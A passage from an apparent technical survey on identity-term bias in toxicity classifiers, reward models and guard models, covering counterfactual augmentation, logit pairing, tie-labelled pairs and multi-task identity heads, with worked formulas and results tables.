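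where $s$ is the part that depends on sentiment and $a$ is the part that stays the same. A word with scores of −11 and −12 has $a=-11.5$ and $s=0.5$. The reward model isn't treating it as a bad thing, only as something that shouldn't be in an answer. Christian and colleagues call the likely result linguistic erasure. A generator trained on such rewards would learn to avoid the term rather than to insult the group.

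However, a low score on both questions can have other causes. Code fragments also score low on both because they answer neither. A good reward model should give "Jews" a low score on the "worst thing" question, since that answer is antisemitic. Only the low score on the "greatest thing" question is surprising, but the name of almost any group would be an odd answer there. A stronger test would compare the score for "Jews" with the scores for names of groups that attract little abuse, such as "Swedes" or "plumbers". If those names scored just as low, the models would be penalizing odd answers rather than identity terms.

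The human comparison also has weaknesses. EloEverything's users are volunteers who don't represent any population and have no incentive to answer truthfully. They see a picture of each item, and they judge two items side by side, while a reward model scores one answer at a time. Some items have thousands of comparisons and others only six.

Ranks also don't reliably show what training would do, because the formula for the optimum depends on differences in reward. In all ten models, most tokens had low scores and a few had much higher ones. Where scores are bunched together, a tiny difference can move a token thousands of places. The reward for a one-word answer also doesn't show how much the same word would lower the reward for a paragraph about, say, civil rights, where the rest of the text provides context.

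### Names that raise the reward

A group's name can also increase a reward. In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) put short statements such as "I am a woman." in front of answers and measured how often a reward model scored one version of an answer higher than another. They trained the reward models themselves, in one case on posts from a Reddit forum for legal advice, where the comment with more upvotes counted as the better of two. The table shows the results for a reward model built on Llama 2 7B.

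| Statement added to the answer | Preferred to the same answer with | How often |
|---|---|---|
| "I am a woman." | No statement | 98.8% |
| "I am a man." | No statement | 93.0% |
| "I am a woman." | "I am a man." | 90.5% |
| "I am black." | No statement | 99.4% |
| "I am white." | No statement | 90.6% |
| "I am black." | "I am white." | 79.4% |

Most of the effect comes from including a self-introduction at all, since any self-introduction scores higher than none. Perhaps comments that open with something personal get more upvotes. Comparisons between groups are more informative. The reward model scored self-introductions from women higher than those from men, and those from Black people higher than those from white people.

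These percentages show how often a statement makes the model prefer one of two identical answers, but not how strong the effect is. To test that, Kumar and colleagues added a statement to one of two different answers and checked whether the model still picked the better one. Without the statement, it did so about 79% of the time. Adding "I am a woman." to the worse answer lowered this by 18 percentage points, "I am black." by 15, and "I am a man." by less than 4.

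The direction of the preference depended on the data. In reward models trained on comparisons from the AI company Anthropic, where a language model had written the answers, answers without an identity statement usually scored higher than answers with one. That is reasonable, because a chatbot that claims to be a woman is saying something false. Results for the racial statements were noisier, but "I am white" tended to beat "I am black". On the harmlessness part of this data, the effect on accuracy was much smaller. Each model seems to have learned whatever its comparisons favored, so the models don't share one prejudice against the same groups.

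*Rejected Dialects*, a 2025 study by Mire and others that Kumar and colleagues cite, found that reward models also penalize African American English. The text doesn't have to name a group to be penalized, as was also true with the toxicity classifiers that Sap and colleagues tested.

*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tested leading open reward models on pairs of answers made from existing tests of social bias. The models scored stereotyped answers lower when the stereotype was about race or religion, but higher when it was about gender or occupation. An average over all categories hides this because the two tendencies cancel out. Models with a higher benchmark rank weren't reliably less biased about gender or occupation.

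The models that avoided stereotypes most strongly scored an irrelevant answer higher than a coherent but stereotypical one. Penalizing the stereotype is right, but if an irrelevant answer scores higher, a generator could learn to change the subject when certain groups come up. This would resemble the avoidance that Christian and colleagues describe.

### Rejected answers or the base model?

Christian and colleagues suggest that reward models learn to avoid identity terms because those terms appear too often in the answers that annotators reject. Developers collect many comparisons using prompts meant to provoke abuse, and abusive answers tend to name their target. The reward model can then learn a negative weight for the name even if the annotators judge every comparison correctly, as with the correctly labeled comments in the Wikipedia experiment.

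Suppose that when only one of two answers names the group, annotators reject it 80% of the time. If the answers differed in no other way, fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to these choices would give the name a weight of ln(0.2/0.8), or −1.39. At $\beta=1$, the optimal generator's odds of naming the group would fall to a quarter of their starting value. At $\beta=0.1$, they would fall to $(1/4)^{10}$ of that value, or about one millionth. In real data, hostile words would explain many of the rejections, so the name's weight would be closer to zero, but a low $\beta$ would still amplify its effect.

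The reward model may also inherit its reaction from the language model it was built from. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested the same ten reward models on 54 versions of the "greatest" and "worst" questions. They compared scores for words about individual achievement, such as "success", with scores for words about relationships, such as "friends". On positive questions, Llama-based models ranked the achievement words higher and the relationship words lower than Gemma-based models did. The Gemma-based models' ten highest-ranked answers included an average of five relationship words and no achievement words, compared with 3.7 and 2.3 for the Llama-based models.

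The original Llama and Gemma models already showed the same contrast in the probabilities they assigned to these words. The researchers trained new reward models from both starting points with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped closing. Largely removing it took roughly 100,000 comparisons from another collection, which still did not close the gap between models built on Alibaba's Qwen and those built on Llama or Gemma. Two reward models from another team still showed a striking gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, though that team's training method deliberately preserves some of the base model's abilities.

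This is strong evidence that reward models can inherit lasting preferences from their base models. But the word lists were about values, not identity groups, so the evidence doesn't show that a low score for "Black people" is inherited.

Kumar and colleagues conclude, by contrast, that the bias comes more from the training data than from the base model. Before training, their base models had different preferences among the identity statements. One preferred "white" to "hispanic", for instance, and another did the reverse. After training on Reddit comparisons, they all tended to prefer "woman" and "black". However, Kumar and colleagues measured the base models differently, by asking them to name the better of two responses, so part of the apparent convergence could come from the change of method.

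The two small models in the 2025 token study can be roughly compared because their developer trained both on the same preference data. Each gave an identity term one of its lowest scores, which fits a common cause in the data. The terms were different, which suggests that the base model also matters. But the models' vocabularies split words differently, and two models are a very small sample.

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) indirectly support the first explanation in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*. For each of two collections, with about 58,000 and 137,000 comparisons, they trained a small reward model 25 times on different parts of the data, so that each comparison was included in 20 runs and left out of 5. If the model predicts a comparison much better when it has trained on it, it has memorized that comparison instead of learning a general rule.

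The reward models relied on simple cues such as length and compliance with a request, especially for comparisons they hadn't seen. Where annotators had preferred a shorter answer or a refusal, the models tended to memorize the exception and kept favoring longer or compliant answers in new cases. They also learned quirks of how the researchers had built the collections of comparisons. In one collection, the strongest influence was which of 21 language models had written each answer.

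Verhoeven and colleagues did not include identity terms among the features they measured, and their analysis finds associations, not causes. But if group names behave like length, a reward model could memorize the few training comparisons in which the better answer names a group and still penalize the name everywhere else. Its accuracy on the training data would then not reveal the shortcut.

The evidence suggests that a reward model's reactions to groups come mainly from the comparison data, and that the base model probably matters most where the comparisons provide little information. Researchers could separate the two causes by training reward models from several base models, once on ordinary comparisons and once on comparisons in which each group's name appears equally often in preferred and rejected answers.

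### From the reward model to the generator

Of the teams whose audits are described here, only Demir and colleagues went on to train a generator with the reward model they had tested. They built 2,582 pairs of prompts that differ only in race (Black or white) or gender (female or male), such as two requests for savings advice. For 1,737 of these pairs, the difference should not affect the answer.

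They first tested the reward model, a recent open one called Skywork-Reward-V2. They took answers that contained no words for race or gender and scored each answer, unchanged, under both versions of its prompt.

| | White compared with Black | Male compared with female |
|---|---|---|
| How often the white or male prompt got the higher reward | 69.0% | 73.8% |
| Average lead, for answers written to the white or male prompt | 0.33 | 0.38 |
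| Average lead, for answers written to the Black or female prompt | 0.15 | 0.09 |

The overall preference for white and male prompts, about 0.24 in both cases, does not affect the generator, because GRPO compares only answers to the same prompt. The difference between the two leads, 0.18 for race and 0.29 for gender, does affect it. The formula at the end of the section on measurement isolates this difference. The reward model gives a small bonus to answers written for the group in the prompt, even when the group should not matter.

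The generator was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that the researchers had first tuned on 10,000 conversations with no people in them. It then treated the groups much alike but wasn't very helpful. Ordinary GRPO made its answers more helpful by the reward model's standards, but widened the gap between groups in yes-or-no decisions such as whether to approve a loan. Accuracy also fell on questions where equal treatment is correct, and language models acting as judges rated the answers less consistent in advice, tone and assumed ability.

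Another comparison ties this to the reward. Demir and colleagues took the answers written for one group, swapped the gender or race words, and scored them under the other group's prompt. Before training, these answers scored about as well as those written for that prompt. After training, they scored worse, so the generator had learned to write differently for each group in ways the reward model favored. Training methods that compared rewards across the two prompts slowed the change, which also points to the reward as a cause, but none of them prevented it.

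The experiment named the group in the prompt rather than the answer, and training made the generator say more about identity, so the result does not show that a reward model's shortcut makes a generator avoid a group. Even a version trained to respond alike to both groups described a male change-management executive as a "human resource expert" and gave a female one the role of "Gender Expertise & Inclusion Champion". The experiment used only one small generator and one reward model, and the judges agreed only weakly after correcting for chance. One standard multiple-choice bias test showed no increase in bias.

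None of these studies counted how often a generator names a group before and after reward training, so the fall from 30% to 5.5% is only calculated from the formula. These counts would be easy to collect.

Image generation shows more directly how a reward can remove people from the output. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examines reward models that score how well a picture matches its prompt or how much people will like it. The researchers began with pictures of people from different racial groups, generated from prompts that don't mention race, such as "A photo of a doctor." An image generator builds each picture from random noise, and the researchers adjusted that noise step by step to raise the reward.

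Optimizing for a higher reward from a model called HPS turned 89.2% of the pictures that didn't show a white person into pictures that did. The figure was 76.1% with ImageReward and 36.2% with CLIP. Pictures of white people overwhelmingly continued to show white people. Optimizing for a lower reward mostly left people's apparent race unchanged, though with HPS and ImageReward it turned some pictures of non-Black people into pictures of Black people. Optimizing with another reward model, PickScore, raised the share of sexualized pictures by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men.

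The reward models' scores for near-identical photographs help explain the shift. HPS and ImageReward ranked photos of white people highest for both flattering descriptions and unflattering ones such as "dishonest". As with the one-word answers, the preference isn't about sentiment, because it stayed the same when the descriptions were negative. Here, though, it favors one group rather than penalizing a term.

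Abdel Magid and colleagues changed only the noise, without training the generator, so their method is closer to picking the best of many drafts. It shows which way the reward pushes the images, but not how far a trained model's output would shift. They measured race by classifying the people in the pictures with CLIP, which is also one of the reward models they tested and the model from which HPS was developed. Some of the measured shift could therefore be a change in how CLIP classifies the pictures, and human viewers might see less of it.

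## Counterfactual augmentation

Many of the errors described so far start in training data where a group's name and abuse often occur together. Developers can weaken that link with counterfactual pairs, which are pairs of texts that differ in only one chosen respect. "Counterfactual augmentation" refers to three methods of doing this, which affect false positives quite differently.

### One sentence, three methods

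Garg and colleagues' ordinary toxicity classifier gave the sentence "Some people are gay" a score of 0.98. Each method pairs this sentence with a copy that has a different identity term, but uses the pair differently.

| Method | Partner text | Use in training |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping the name | "Some people are straight" | Both texts count as harmless examples |
| Flipping the label | "Some people are disgustingly gay" | The original counts as harmless and the partner as toxic |
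| Logit pairing | "Some people are straight" | Any difference between the two scores adds a penalty |

Swapping one identity term for another while keeping the label trains the classifier to give the same label whichever group is named. Adding or removing hostility while keeping the identity term, and changing the label to match, trains it to base the label on the hostility. Logit pairing also uses swapped text, but it penalizes differences between the original and swapped texts' scores instead of adding the swapped text as a labelled example.

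### Swapping the name

Garg and colleagues trained their classifiers on 160,000 Wikipedia comments. They added copies of comments in which they replaced one group's name with another's, and kept the original label. They used 35 identity terms for these swaps and held others back for testing.

Counterfactual augmentation can equalize the weights of two groups' names in naive Bayes, the simple classifier from the second section. In the invented collection of 100,000 comments, the group's name appears in 300 toxic and 450 benign comments and has a weight of 1.79. If a second group's name appears in 50 toxic and 450 benign comments, its weight is zero. After adding a copy of each of these comments with one name swapped for the other, each name appears in 350 toxic and 900 benign comments, and both have a weight of 1.23.

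The two groups now get equal scores, but partly because the second group's scores went up. Any mention of either group still counts as evidence of toxicity. Adding benign mentions, as in the Wikipedia experiment, lowered the first group's weight to about 0.02 in the same example.

The scores from Garg and colleagues' neural network moved in the direction this predicts, though not as far. The score for "Some people are gay" fell from 0.98 to 0.82, and the score for "Some people are straight" rose from 0.02 to 0.11. Over all benign comments in the test set, the average change in score after a swap fell only from 0.140 to 0.127. On benign template sentences, it rose from 0.180 to 0.226.

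### Penalizing the difference

Counterfactual logit pairing adds a second term to the quantity that training minimizes:

$$\sum_{x}J\big(f(x),y\big)+\lambda\sum_{x}\mathbb{E}_{x'\in\Phi(x)}\big|g(x)-g(x')\big|$$

The first sum is the ordinary classification error. In the second, $g(x)$ is the logit, which is the score expressed as log-odds, and $\Phi(x)$ is the set of swapped copies. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. To save computation, Garg and colleagues drew one random copy of each comment instead of averaging over all of them.

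Scores of 0.98 and 0.02 correspond to logits of about 3.9 and −3.9, so the pair in the table adds a penalty of $7.8\lambda$. If both sentences scored 0.98, the penalty would be zero, so only the ordinary error term stops the classifier from labeling both toxic.

The pairing penalty closes small gaps that remain between a comment and its swapped copy when a classifier is trained on the copies alone. In that training, the gradient on each logit equals the score minus the label. If a benign comment (label 0) scores 0.01 and its copy scores 0.10, the gradients are only 0.01 and 0.10, although the logits are 2.4 apart. The pairing penalty adds a gradient of constant size $\lambda$ that pushes the two logits together until they are equal.

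The table compares the three classifiers, with $\lambda=5$ for logit pairing.

| | Ordinary | Swapped copies | Logit pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of "Some people are gay" | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.14 |
| Score of "Some people are straight" | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Score of "Some people are Muslim" | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Average swap gap, benign comments | 0.140 | 0.127 | 0.002 |
| Average swap gap, toxic comments | 0.241 | 0.155 | 0.004 |
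| Average swap gap, benign comments, held-out terms | 0.091 | 0.087 | 0.076 |
| Difference between groups in benign comments passed | 0.084 | 0.065 | 0.041 |
| Difference between groups in toxic comments caught | 0.082 | 0.083 | 0.112 |

Neither method hurt overall performance, as every classifier had an AUC between 0.962 and 0.964 on ordinary comments. But on comments that contain an identity term, the classifiers with smaller swap gaps passed more of the benign comments and caught fewer of the toxic ones. Logit pairing also made the share of toxic comments caught vary more between groups.

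As with the "blind" classifier, the scores can be equal for all groups and still be too high. To prevent this, a developer could include neutral words in the swaps, so that "Some people are gay" is also paired with "Some people are tall".

### Swaps that change the meaning

A program that swaps group names and keeps the label would turn the earlier joke about Canadians and money into an antisemitic one and add it to the training data as a harmless example. Logit pairing has the same problem because it pushes the classifier to give both jokes the same score.

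Garg and colleagues examined the errors of their logit-pairing classifier for comments whose toxicity would change if the identity term were swapped. The classifier missed 83 toxic comments with identity terms that the ordinary classifier had caught, and caught 20 that the ordinary one had missed. One of the researchers judged that a swap would have changed whether the comment was toxic in 27 of the 83 and none of the 20. Changed meanings therefore explain about a third of the new misses. Many of the others may be comments that the ordinary classifier flagged partly because they named a group.

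Swapping identity terms can change a comment's meaning, so Garg and colleagues also tried pairing only benign comments. The gap on toxic comments still fell from 0.241 to 0.029, because training had given the different identity terms nearly the same internal representation, which the network also used in toxic comments. Developers therefore can't easily confine the penalty's effect to the pairs they choose.

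### Names that are not on the list

Both methods need a list of identity terms, and the table shows that the benefit carries over only slightly to held-out terms. Logit pairing nearly eliminated the gap for terms used in training, but reduced it only from 0.091 to 0.076 for held-out terms. It could even raise the score of a harmless sentence with a held-out term, as when "Some people are Christian" went from 0.04 to 0.14.

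A longer list would help with new names and slang, but a text can also refer to a group without naming it. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022) describes a language model that rewrites comments. Given the instruction "make this not about Muslims", the model turned one comment into a remark about yarmulkes, the caps that many Jewish men wear. The method is meant to test toxicity classifiers for false positives. Developers could also use such rewrites in training, but they would have to check that the original label still fits each one.

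### Editing a text until its label flips

The best-known version of label flipping comes from Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*. They paid crowdworkers to turn positive film reviews into negative ones and vice versa, and told them to keep each review coherent and make no unnecessary changes. Each edit took about five minutes and cost 65 cents.

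The method works because editors leave words unchanged when they don't need to alter them to flip the label. If "horror" appears mostly in negative reviews, a classifier learns to treat the word as negative. But an editor who makes a horror film's review positive has no reason to remove the word. The original and the edited review then each contain "horror" once, with opposite labels, so within these pairs the word's weight in naive Bayes is log 1, or zero. The same would happen to "gay" if editors removed the hostility from every toxic comment about gay people and kept the word.

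The table shows the percent accuracy of two classifiers, BERT and a simple support vector machine (SVM) that counts words. Each training set had 3,400 reviews.

| Training data | SVM, original reviews | SVM, edited reviews | BERT, original reviews | BERT, edited reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |
| Half originals, half edited | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |

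The edited data lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews by less than two points but raised it on text from other sources. BERT's accuracy rose from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews, from 79.3% to 82.9% on tweets and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp reviews.

These tasks did not involve toxicity, and the edited reviews had their own quirks. An SVM trained only on edited reviews was 91.2% accurate on other edited reviews but 58.3% on originals. The editors' most common insertions included "great", "best" and "bad", so they probably relied on a few obvious sentiment words, which a classifier can learn as a new shortcut.

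### When edited data raise false positives

Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, tested label-flipping edits in training data for hate speech and sexism classifiers. They trained one set of classifiers on original texts and another on a mix in which edited texts replaced some of the originals. They then counted errors on tweets containing identity terms or gendered words, and on *HateCheck*, the suite of short test sentences described earlier. These are the results for BERT.

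| Task and test set | False positives, original data | False positives, with edits | Misses, original data | Misses, with edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, tweets | 36% | 43% | 44% | 24% |
| Sexism, tweets | 16% | 37% | 64% | 33% |
| Hate speech, *HateCheck* | 24% | 8% | 35% | 13% |
| Sexism, *HateCheck* | 32% | 49% | 57% | 41% |

In three of the four tests, the edited data raised false positives on text that mentions identity or gender, the error that counterfactual pairs are supposed to reduce. A simpler word-based classifier showed the same increase in all four tests.

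The classifiers also missed less, so part of the change comes from a stricter operating point. For hate speech in tweets, the two error rates added up to 80 points before and 67 after, which suggests a better classifier with too low a threshold. For sexism in *HateCheck*, the total went from 89 to 90, so the edits only made that classifier stricter. Sen and colleagues don't report AUCs, which would separate these effects, or error rates on tweets without identity terms. The results therefore don't show that false positives rose more for text about groups than for other text.

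Whether counterfactual augmentation weakens an identity-term shortcut may depend on which word the editor changes. An editor can make "I hate Muslims" non-hateful by changing it to "I love Muslims" or to "I hate Mondays". Both edits are minimal, and both new labels are correct. The first kind of edit keeps "Muslims" in both versions, so the word doesn't predict the label. The second kind leaves it only in the hateful version, so in those pairs the word predicts the label perfectly.

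Sen and colleagues compared these kinds of edits by training on edits to identity words, on other edits such as added negation, and on an equal mixture. BERT produced the most false positives for hate speech when trained on edits to identity words, and the mixture reduced them without a loss in overall performance. The one improvement in the table fits this account. In the hate speech data, 55% of the edits changed emotional words, and the augmented classifier learned not to flag sentences such as "I absolutely adore Muslims". This helps on *HateCheck*, which has many such sentences, but evidently helped less on real tweets.

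Edits that replace identity words can be useful because they teach a hate speech classifier that a hostile word isn't enough to make a sentence hate speech. For example, "I hate Mondays" is allowed. The classifier also needs pairs that keep a group's name and change the hostile wording, so that it learns that naming a group isn't enough either.

Repetitive edits can also make a classifier ignore real evidence. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) analyzes a case in which several features determine the label but editors change only some of them. The unchanged features then appear with both labels, as "horror" does in the film reviews, so training lowers their weight even though they matter. According to the paper, this can easily happen when crowdworkers rely on simple patterns.

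For toxicity, the risk depends on the direction of the edit. Making an abusive comment harmless requires removing everything hostile, because one remaining insult keeps it toxic. But an editor can make harmless comments abusive by adding the same familiar insult every time, and those edits then give the classifier no examples of sarcasm or coded hostility.

One answer is to make the rewrites more varied. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer et al., 2022) used a language model to make larger and more natural changes to film reviews while keeping them similar to the originals. Training on these rewrites improved sentiment classifiers, in some settings by more than training on human edits did. However, when the two texts in a pair differ in many ways, we can no longer tell which difference changed the label.

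### Debiasing without pairs

Writing and checking pairs is slow, so Zhou and colleagues tested automated alternatives on the 86,000 tweets described earlier. They did not test counterfactual augmentation. One approach trains a crude classifier on trigger words alone, combines it with a full classifier during training, and then discards the crude one. This is meant to make the full classifier learn whatever the trigger words can't explain. Another approach trains on only a third of the tweets, chosen by how hard they are for a classifier to learn.

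| Training method | Accuracy | False positives, neutral group names | False positives, swear words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.2% | 10.2% | 64.7% |
| With a classifier for all trigger words | 90.4% | 11.2% | 44.6% |
| Random third of the tweets | 94.1% | 9.3% | 67.2% |
| Hardest third of the tweets | 94.5% | 6.3% | 62.0% |

The crude classifier reduced errors on swear words but not on neutral group names, and it lowered accuracy by almost four points. Neutral names were only weakly correlated with toxicity in these tweets, so a classifier based on trigger words could learn little about them. Training on the hardest tweets reduced false positives on group names without lowering accuracy, but it hardly changed the errors on swear words.

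Zhou and colleagues used a kind of counterfactual pair for African American English, to correct labels rather than add texts. They took tweets in the dialect that had been labelled toxic and had GPT-3 translate them into white-aligned English. If a classifier rated the translation as harmless, they relabelled the original as harmless. This changed 954 of 8,260 labels, and the researchers agreed with 84% of the changes in a sample of 50.

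False positives on tweets in the dialect fell from 16.8% to 12.7%, a larger drop than with any of the automated methods. These rates use the original test labels, some of which are probably wrong in the same way. The result makes sense because some of the error was in the annotations, and pairs that keep the old label would have copied it. Zhou and colleagues caution that the approach wouldn't work for group names, because replacing a minority group's name with a majority group's changes the sentence's meaning.

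### Benign mirrors in HaloGuard 1.0

In July 2026, Astroware AI released an open guard model that screens users' prompts before they reach a language model. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes how the guard was built around label-flipping pairs. Its developers divided 29 harmful policies into 2,416 subcategories and gave each one a benign "mirror" that keeps the topic and much of the vocabulary but changes the purpose. For example, a prompt about choosing an accelerant for arson might have a mirror about how forensic scientists detect accelerants. Language models wrote the prompts, and the source pool contains about 156,000 benign twins.

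The mirrors are more than minimal edits. Each has one of nine legitimate purposes, such as law, history, journalism or clinical work, and refers to real cases, statutes or institutions. This makes the benign prompts more realistic, but a classifier might also learn to treat a scholarly tone as safe. The developers tried to prevent this by giving both prompts in a pair a similar style. They also kept each pair together when splitting the data, so the guard was never tested on one prompt after training on the other.

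On seven English benchmarks, the smaller version, with 0.8 billion parameters, had an average false positive rate of 4.3% and a miss rate of 9.5%. Its average F1 score was 90.9, compared with 87.0 for the best of the other open guards. The report gives the larger version's false positive rate as 3.5% in some places and 4.7% in another.

It isn't clear how much of this comes from the pairs, because the developers report no comparison with a version trained without the mirrors. The training data also contain adversarial rewrites, disguised and encoded prompts, and a large collection of ordinary harmless requests. Four of the seven benchmarks belong to collections whose training portions supplied example phrasing for HaloGuard's data, which may give it an advantage over some competitors.

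The developers also do not test identity terms. They report no results by group and leave insults, stand-alone hate speech and identity attacks for a later release. The closest evidence is their review of 1,420 apparent errors. They concluded that the benchmarks had wrongly labeled prompts such as "Tell me a joke about men" as harmful, and that the guard had correctly passed them.

Augmentation can also create this kind of shortcut, as it did in an early version of the guard. The developers had translated only the harmful prompts into other languages, so the guard learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of danger. It confidently flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today". The developers then translated both the harmful and the harmless prompt in each pair.

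This fixed only part of the problem, and balanced labels evidently don't guarantee equal treatment. In the developers' own multilingual test, the smaller guard wrongly flagged 22.1% of harmless prompts in English, 68.5% in Indic languages and 62.7% in Southeast Asian languages. The developers blame thin coverage of harmful content in those languages, but harmful prompts are also a smaller share of the training data there (about 30%, compared with 45% in English), which on its own should make the guard more lenient.

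### Pairs for reward models

A reward model can also learn from pairs, with the labels "better" and "worse" instead of "harmless" and "toxic". *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called Crome, in which a language model lists the qualities that matter in an answer, such as accuracy, and then rewrites the answer to be better or worse in one of them. The reward model is trained on pairs of original and rewritten answers so that it learns which qualities should change the reward.

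Other pairs show what shouldn't. Crome takes two answers and attaches them to an unrelated question, so that neither is any use, and labels them a tie. With $\Delta$ for the difference in reward and $\sigma(\Delta)$ for the Bradley–Terry probability, training minimizes

$$-\sum_{\text{ranked pairs}}\ln\sigma(\Delta)\;-\;\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{\text{ties}}\big[\ln\sigma(\Delta)+\ln\sigma(-\Delta)\big],$$

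where $\Delta$ in the first sum is the better answer's lead. The second sum is smallest when every tied pair has equal rewards.

Labelling two off-topic answers as a tie could, in principle, remove a reward model's penalty on group names without a list of them. Suppose the question is how long to boil an egg, and one answer describes a gay choir and the other a brass band. The tie label trains the reward model to give the word "gay" no value of its own. But the same rule would also label a polite off-topic answer and an abusive one as a tie, even though abuse is bad in reply to any question.

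The tie penalty is also weak against small gaps. When $\lambda=1$, its gradient with respect to the difference is $\tfrac12\tanh(\Delta/2)$, which is 0.38 for a gap of 2 but only 0.05 for a gap of 0.2. In the last section's example, a gap that small removed most mentions of a group. A penalty on the absolute difference, like the one in logit pairing, would not weaken as the gap shrinks.

Srivastava and colleagues compared Crome with ordinary training and with RRM, an earlier augmentation method. On the safety part of RewardBench, a reward model built on Gemma 2 9B and trained with the Bradley–Terry formula chose the better answer 84.1% of the time with Crome, 73.1% with RRM and 69.3% with ordinary training. On the harder chat questions, the same model did worse with Crome than with RRM (65.8% against 69.2%). When the researchers used the reward models to pick the best of several answers,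 harmful requests succeeded less often with Crome, and the refusal rate on benign prompts stayed similar.

*RRM* (2024) aims to separate qualities that depend on the prompt from features that raise the reward regardless of the prompt. According to *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), RRM adds comparisons between answers to a prompt and random answers to other prompts. A group's name can be such a feature, but the method usually targets features like length and format.

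Most work in this area also doesn't test whether rewards change with a group's name. Crome's main experiments test whether rewards remain stable under paraphrasing and irrelevant additions. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) tests its reward model for sensitivity to length and to flattery of the user. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) is an exception because one of its four tests is for discrimination.

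Demir and colleagues ran the most direct test with group names. Their paired training methods slowed the growth of differences between groups but did not prevent it, and they kept most of the gain in helpfulness. One method did well when the generator chose between fixed answers but clearly worse when it wrote freely. A reward model or generator that passes a multiple-choice test of equal treatment may therefore still treat groups differently in the answers people read.

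## Diversified heads

Developers can change what a classifier has to predict by adding heads (final output layers) to a shared network, whereas counterfactual augmentation changes the texts it learns from. One method adds identity heads, which predict labels other than toxicity, such as which groups a text mentions. Another adds disagreeing heads, which all learn the same toxicity labels but are penalized during training for making the same decisions on unlabelled text.

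### Heads that recognize identities

The idea behind identity heads is that a network which has to report "this text mentions gay people" separately from "this text is toxic" may stop confusing the two. Vaidya, Mai and Ning (2019), in *Empirical Analysis of Multi-Task Learning for Reducing Identity Bias*, tried it on 1.8 million comments from Civil Comments. Their network has one toxicity head and nine identity heads. Only about 405,000 of the comments had identity labels, so they trained another network to fill in the rest. The main network then minimizes

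$$\sum_{n}w_n\Big[\alpha\,J(\hat y_n,y_n)+(1-\alpha)\sum_{k=1}^{9}J(\hat y_n^{k},y_n^{k})\Big],$$

where $J$ is the ordinary classification error, $y_n$ is the toxicity label of comment $n$ and $y_n^k$ says whether the comment mentions identity $k$. They set $\alpha$ to 0.6. The weight $w_n$ is 3 for benign comments that mention an identity and 1 for all others.

The identity heads improved the results on text about groups. BPSN AUC, on which low values suggest false positives for a group, rose by about 5 to 7 percent for comments about gay, Black, Muslim and Jewish people. An average of the nine Subgroup AUCs, weighted toward the lowest-scoring groups, rose from 0.9325 for the best single-task network to 0.9407, while the overall AUC rose only from 0.9697 to 0.9709. On a handful of template sentences, the network with identity heads scored harmless ones at 0.40 or less and toxic ones at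 0.80 or more. A variant whose extra heads predicted kinds of toxicity, such as threats and insults, did no better than a single-task network, so adding just any extra heads is not enough.

The triple weight could explain much of this. In the invented collection of 100,000 comments, the group's name has a naive Bayes weight of 1.79. Counting each of the 450 benign mentions three times lowers it to 0.70 without any identity heads. Vaidya and colleagues don't report results for a network with only the weighting or only the heads, so their result supports only the combination.

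Identity heads may also not be enough by themselves. The toxicity head has its own weights on the output of the shared layers, and only the toxicity part of the loss trains them. If a name predicts toxic labels in the training data, using it still lowers that part of the loss. Identity heads can make the shared layers represent the name separately from the hostility, which makes it easier for the toxicity head either to ignore the name or to use it.

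### A toxicity reward with identity heads

In *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-Based Language Models*, Faal, Schmitt and Yu (2022) used such a classifier to train a generator. Their reward model is a BERT network with six heads. The first predicts whether a comment is toxic, and the second predicts the kind of toxicity. The other four predict which genders, religions, ethnicities and sexual orientations the comment mentions. They trained every head except the first for two passes through the data, because they considered its task the easiest, and then trained all six for three more passes.

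For the toxicity head, they counted a comment as toxic if at least half of its annotators called it toxic, and as benign only if none did. This left out roughly 396,000 disputed comments, more than a fifth of the collection. The reward model therefore learned mostly from clear cases, although it most needs to be right about harmless mentions of identity terms that some annotators misread.

The generator was the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. It continued prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence beginnings from the web. The toxicity head gave a positive reward for non-toxic continuations and a negative one for toxic continuations, and the other five heads did not directly affect the reward. A drift penalty like the one described in the section on rewards kept the generator near its starting point. Without it, the text became incoherent, and one continuation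 just repeated "with the relationship".

Faal and colleagues adjusted the penalty during training to aim for a KL divergence of 18. That target is tight enough to keep the text fluent but far too loose to protect mentions of a group. If 30% of the starting model's continuations name a group, a generator that never names it but otherwise keeps the same relative probabilities has a KL divergence from the starting model of only −ln(0.7), or 0.36.

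To evaluate the result, they generated 20 continuations per prompt and scored them with Perspective. The "toxicity probability" is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scored 0.5 or more. On 2,000 toxic prompts, training lowered this probability from 70% to 4%, compared with 45% for DAPT, which trains the generator further on non-toxic text. On 2,000 non-toxic prompts, it fell from 23% to 0.5%, compared with 14% for DAPT.

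They then tested the generator on BOLD, a collection of sentence beginnings from Wikipedia about religions and people of different genders and ethnicities. The table shows the toxicity probability and perplexity of the generated text.

| Prompts about | Toxicity, GPT-2 | Toxicity, DAPT | Toxicity, six-head reward | Perplexity, GPT-2 | Perplexity, DAPT | Perplexity, six-head reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
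| Women | 52.5% | 29.8% | 2.2% | 71.2 | 80.4 | 77.7 |
| Men | 43.4% | 24.4% | 2.0% | 73.5 | 75.6 | 76.2 |
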